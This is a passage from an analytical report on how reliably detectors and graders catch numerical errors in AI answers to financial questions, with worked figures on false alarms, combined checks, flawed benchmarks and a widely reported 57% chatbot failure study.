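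The top row is typical of tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 error detectors on six sets of questions, four of which had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The second row matches the error rate that *FinGround* found in figures calculated by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The bottom row is close to VeriFin's results on GPT-5.5's answers about company totals, where only 7.5% of the rejections were correct.

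The detector has the same AUROC in every row. A detector can therefore match its published score on a new model and still give the user mostly false alarms.

Automatic blocking is hard to justify when the model is accurate. At an error rate of 28%, deleting every flagged figure removes 2,520 wrong figures and 432 right ones. At 2%, it removes 180 wrong figures and 588 right ones, so blocking makes sense only if a wrong figure does more than three times as much harm as a missing one.

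The detector is still useful for deciding what to review. When 2% of figures are wrong, a reviewer finds an error in about one in four flagged figures, compared with one in 50 when choosing at random. The reviewer also has fewer flags to read, 768 instead of 2,952. But people may stop taking the warnings seriously when about three in four are false.

For 85% of the flags to still be right at an error rate of 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.3%. The catch rate may also fall as models improve, since Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a greater share of their errors in every sample. If the detector caught only 60% of the remaining errors and its false-alarm rate stayed at 6%, 17% of its flags would be right.

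Error rates per figure can also falsely reassure someone who has to sign off a whole document. If 2% of figures are wrong and errors are independent, 64% of reports with 50 figures contain at least one error. Correcting everything the detector catches reduces the error rate to 0.2%, but about one report in ten still contains an error. In practice errors cluster, since misreading the scale of one table can spoil every figure taken from it. At the same error rate, clustering would leave fewer reports with errors, but more errors in each.

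### Adding a second check

The share of errors that gets past any two checks depends on how much their misses overlap. If one check misses 40% of errors, another misses 30%, and their misses are independent, 12% get past both (0.40 × 0.30). If the first check also misses every error the second misses, 30% get past both and the first check adds nothing. If the two checks never miss the same error, none get past both.

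At the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models, their formula gives about 18%.

A second check also brings its own false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 figures are wrong, each check wrongly flags 6% of right figures, and both their misses and their false alarms are independent:

| Rule for flagging a figure | Errors caught (of 200) | False alarms | Flags that are right |
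|---|---|---|---|
| The better check flags it | 140 | 588 | 19% |
| Either check flags it | 176 | 1,141 | 13% |
| Both checks flag it | 84 | 35 | 70% |

Accepting flags from either check catches 36 more errors than the better check alone, but adds about 15 false alarms for each additional error caught. Requiring both checks to agree makes the flags much more reliable but misses more than half of the errors. The first rule is better for users who want to find as many errors as possible, and the second is better for those who want to block figures automatically.

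Few tests measure how much the errors missed by different checks overlap. In Nguyen and Bagci's test, the recipes missed two of the 16 errors and the Opus audit missed four others, so together they caught all 16. This is weak evidence that the two checks complement each other, because with so few errors there would be a 55% chance of no overlap even if the misses were independent.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined four of their detectors and did no better than with the best one alone. All four used activations from the same model, so their misses probably overlapped heavily. Combining a probe with a program that recalculates from the filing could help more, because the two have less in common, but this is untested.

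### Test sets that give away the answer

A detector's catch rate can also be lower in use than in the test if the test contained clues that real answers lack. Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such clues in tests of probes and uncertainty measures. In four of their six test sets, the model's prompt contains prepared answers, some right and some wrong, and the detector works from the model's reaction to these rather than from an answer the model wrote.

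Prepared wrong answers often differ from right ones in their wording. To measure this, the researchers built a control that compares the words in the wrong answers with those in the reference answers, without using a language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval (a popular set of general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, and about 0.7 on the other two sets with prepared answers. A detector that does well on these sets may have learned to recognise a style of writing.

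The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between a model's activations at four depths in the network. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers, but only 0.62 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote its own answers to the questions.

The other two test sets don't put prepared answers in the prompt. RAGTruth has answers based on source passages, which experts labelled, and HaluBench has questions from several fields. (HaluBench is a different set from HalluBench, Kumar and colleagues' questions about company filings.) These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

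| Method | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT probe | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA, a simpler probe from 2023 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variation in activations over ten samples | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Word-comparison control | 0.77 | Not applicable |

The probes did well on HaluBench across 12 models, with an average AUROC of 0.88. The control scored 0.77, which suggests that HaluBench's wording contains clues too, so the probes' real advantage there is smaller than it looks. The paper concludes that every method is near chance on RAGTruth, with scores from 0.43 to 0.57, but its own results include a score of 0.78 from a method that needs ten extra samples per question.

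Like Wang's probes, DRIFT didn't transfer well. In a separate test, a version trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on other HaluBench questions and 0.48 to 0.60 on the remaining five sets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report results for numerical errors, so their scores can't be used to estimate how well a detector catches wrong figures. Their low scores for uncertainty measures therefore don't contradict the good results Ciosek and colleagues got with semantic entropy on arithmetic.

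The problem with prepared answers affects numerical tests, as the odd decimals in FinVerBench and the long wrong answers in PHANTOM show. Wang's test is less vulnerable because the models wrote their own answers, but the result for the untrained network suggests that the text still contained some clues.

### Graders that count matching words

A test can also inflate scores by grading answers badly. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that many studies have used to decide whether an answer is right. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. The length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer is the precision, its length divided by the length of the reference is the recall, and the score is the F1 of the two. By convention, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as wrong.

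This works badly for figures. Suppose the reference is "8.2%" and a model answers "Apple's operating expenses rose 8.2% in fiscal 2025." If 8.2% counts as one word, one of the answer's eight words matches the reference. Precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.22, so the grader marks a correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "Operating expenses rose 8.2%" and the model answers "Operating expenses rose 7.5%", three of the four words match. F1 is 0.75, so the grader marks a wrong answer as right.

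In the study, people graded 200 of a Mistral model's answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o mini judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. These rates would probably be higher on a random sample, but the difference between the two graders is large.

The detectors' measured performance depended on the grader. On one set of search questions, a detector based on the Mistral model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.58 with the judge. The paper describes this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is relative to the lower score, and the drop from the ROUGE-L score is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable, with its average AUROC over three sets of questions falling from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and hardly changing for Llama.

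The inflation comes largely from answer length. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, so any detector whose score rises with length appears to catch errors. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the content, a reported AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Answer length also helped somewhat in predicting errors, because wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge graded them. With a few example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a much more complicated method, scored only slightly higher, at 0.77 and 0.73.

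All the questions were trivia or similar, with no arithmetic, so the effects may differ in size for calculations. The lesson for numerical work is that a grader should extract the figures and compare their values, as the graders used by Wang and by Hall and colleagues do. The grader still needs a sound answer key, which FinanceBench lacked for some of its questions.

### What the 57% figure measures

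Tests of the chatbots that people use may not be a better guide than research benchmarks. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that AI models got 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that provides AI software to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in how people see general-purpose chatbots.

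*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, 121 questions five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The average failure rate was 57%, excluding one model that is no longer available.

Requiring everything to be right makes failure likely even if most of an answer is correct. If a question has five requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it will pass 59% of the time, or 35% with ten requirements. This standard is reasonable for pension advice, where one missing deadline can be costly, but it means the 57% can't be compared with an error rate per figure.

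Many of the failures also had nothing to do with arithmetic. The easiest questions needed no calculation, and the models still failed 46% of the time. Randall gives shares for four types of failure:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete in some way that no other category covers | 37.1% |
| Required figure, limit or deadline left out | 18.4% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% |
| Outdated guidance | 2.3% |

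These add up to 63.9%. If each failure belongs to only one category, calculation errors account for at most the remaining 36.1% of failures, or about a fifth of all answers. The true share is probably lower, because the remainder also includes other mistakes. The published breakdown doesn't give a separate rate for calculation errors.

The failure rate was 88% on hard questions, which Randall describes as scenarios with several parts, in which tax rules interact and precise figures matter. A model could fail one of these without making any arithmetic mistake. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, instead presents 88% as the failure rate for questions with multi-step calculations.

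The examples in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* are mostly of this kind. Some models advised people in debt to pay off their highest-interest loans before rent and council tax, which could lead to eviction. Claude invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Recalculating the figures in such answers would not reveal the problem, and a missing figure cannot be recalculated, so even a perfect numerical check would have left most of Saturn's failures in place.

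The study is still useful as a warning about relying on a chatbot alone. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%. However, the published accounts don't specify whether the models could search the web or run code. Either could change the results considerably, since web search helps with current tax rules and code helps with calculations.

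### Errors in professional work

Randall cites a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, that most finance firms have sent a client an AI-generated error. A firm that sends out thousands of figures could easily do this once, even with a very low error rate. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that even the world's largest accounting firms had not brought hallucinations under control.

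There is little evidence on how well checks work inside such firms. FinGround's pilot is one of the few measurements, and it relied on analysts to notice the errors that the checks missed. An audit of randomly chosen approved figures would have given a better estimate of how many there were.

### How often current models are wrong

The value of a flag depends on the model's error rate, so an outdated error rate can mislead a user as much as a poor detector can. FinGround's 28% comes from models several generations old, and the error rates in *FAITH* come from models dating from 2025 or earlier.

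More recent error rates are lower for simple questions but vary widely with the task. GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.5% of Hall and colleagues' questions about company totals. On shareholdings, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 put correct numbers in the wrong account at a rate of 17% to 18%. That rate excludes other kinds of error, so the overall error rates were higher.

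None of the studies covered here tests the newest models with code tools on a broad range of financial and table questions. Code should mainly reduce arithmetic errors, so a larger share of the remaining errors would come from choosing the wrong operands or definitions. A detector tuned on older models' mistakes may be less effective on this new mix of errors, even if its false-alarm rate stays the same.

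A firm can estimate the error rate for its own work by checking a random sample of figures against their sources. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%, by the formula used earlier for VeriFin's false accepts. The sample has to include figures the detector didn't flag, because any errors it missed are among them. The firm would need a new sample whenever it changed the model or began using it for a different kind of question.
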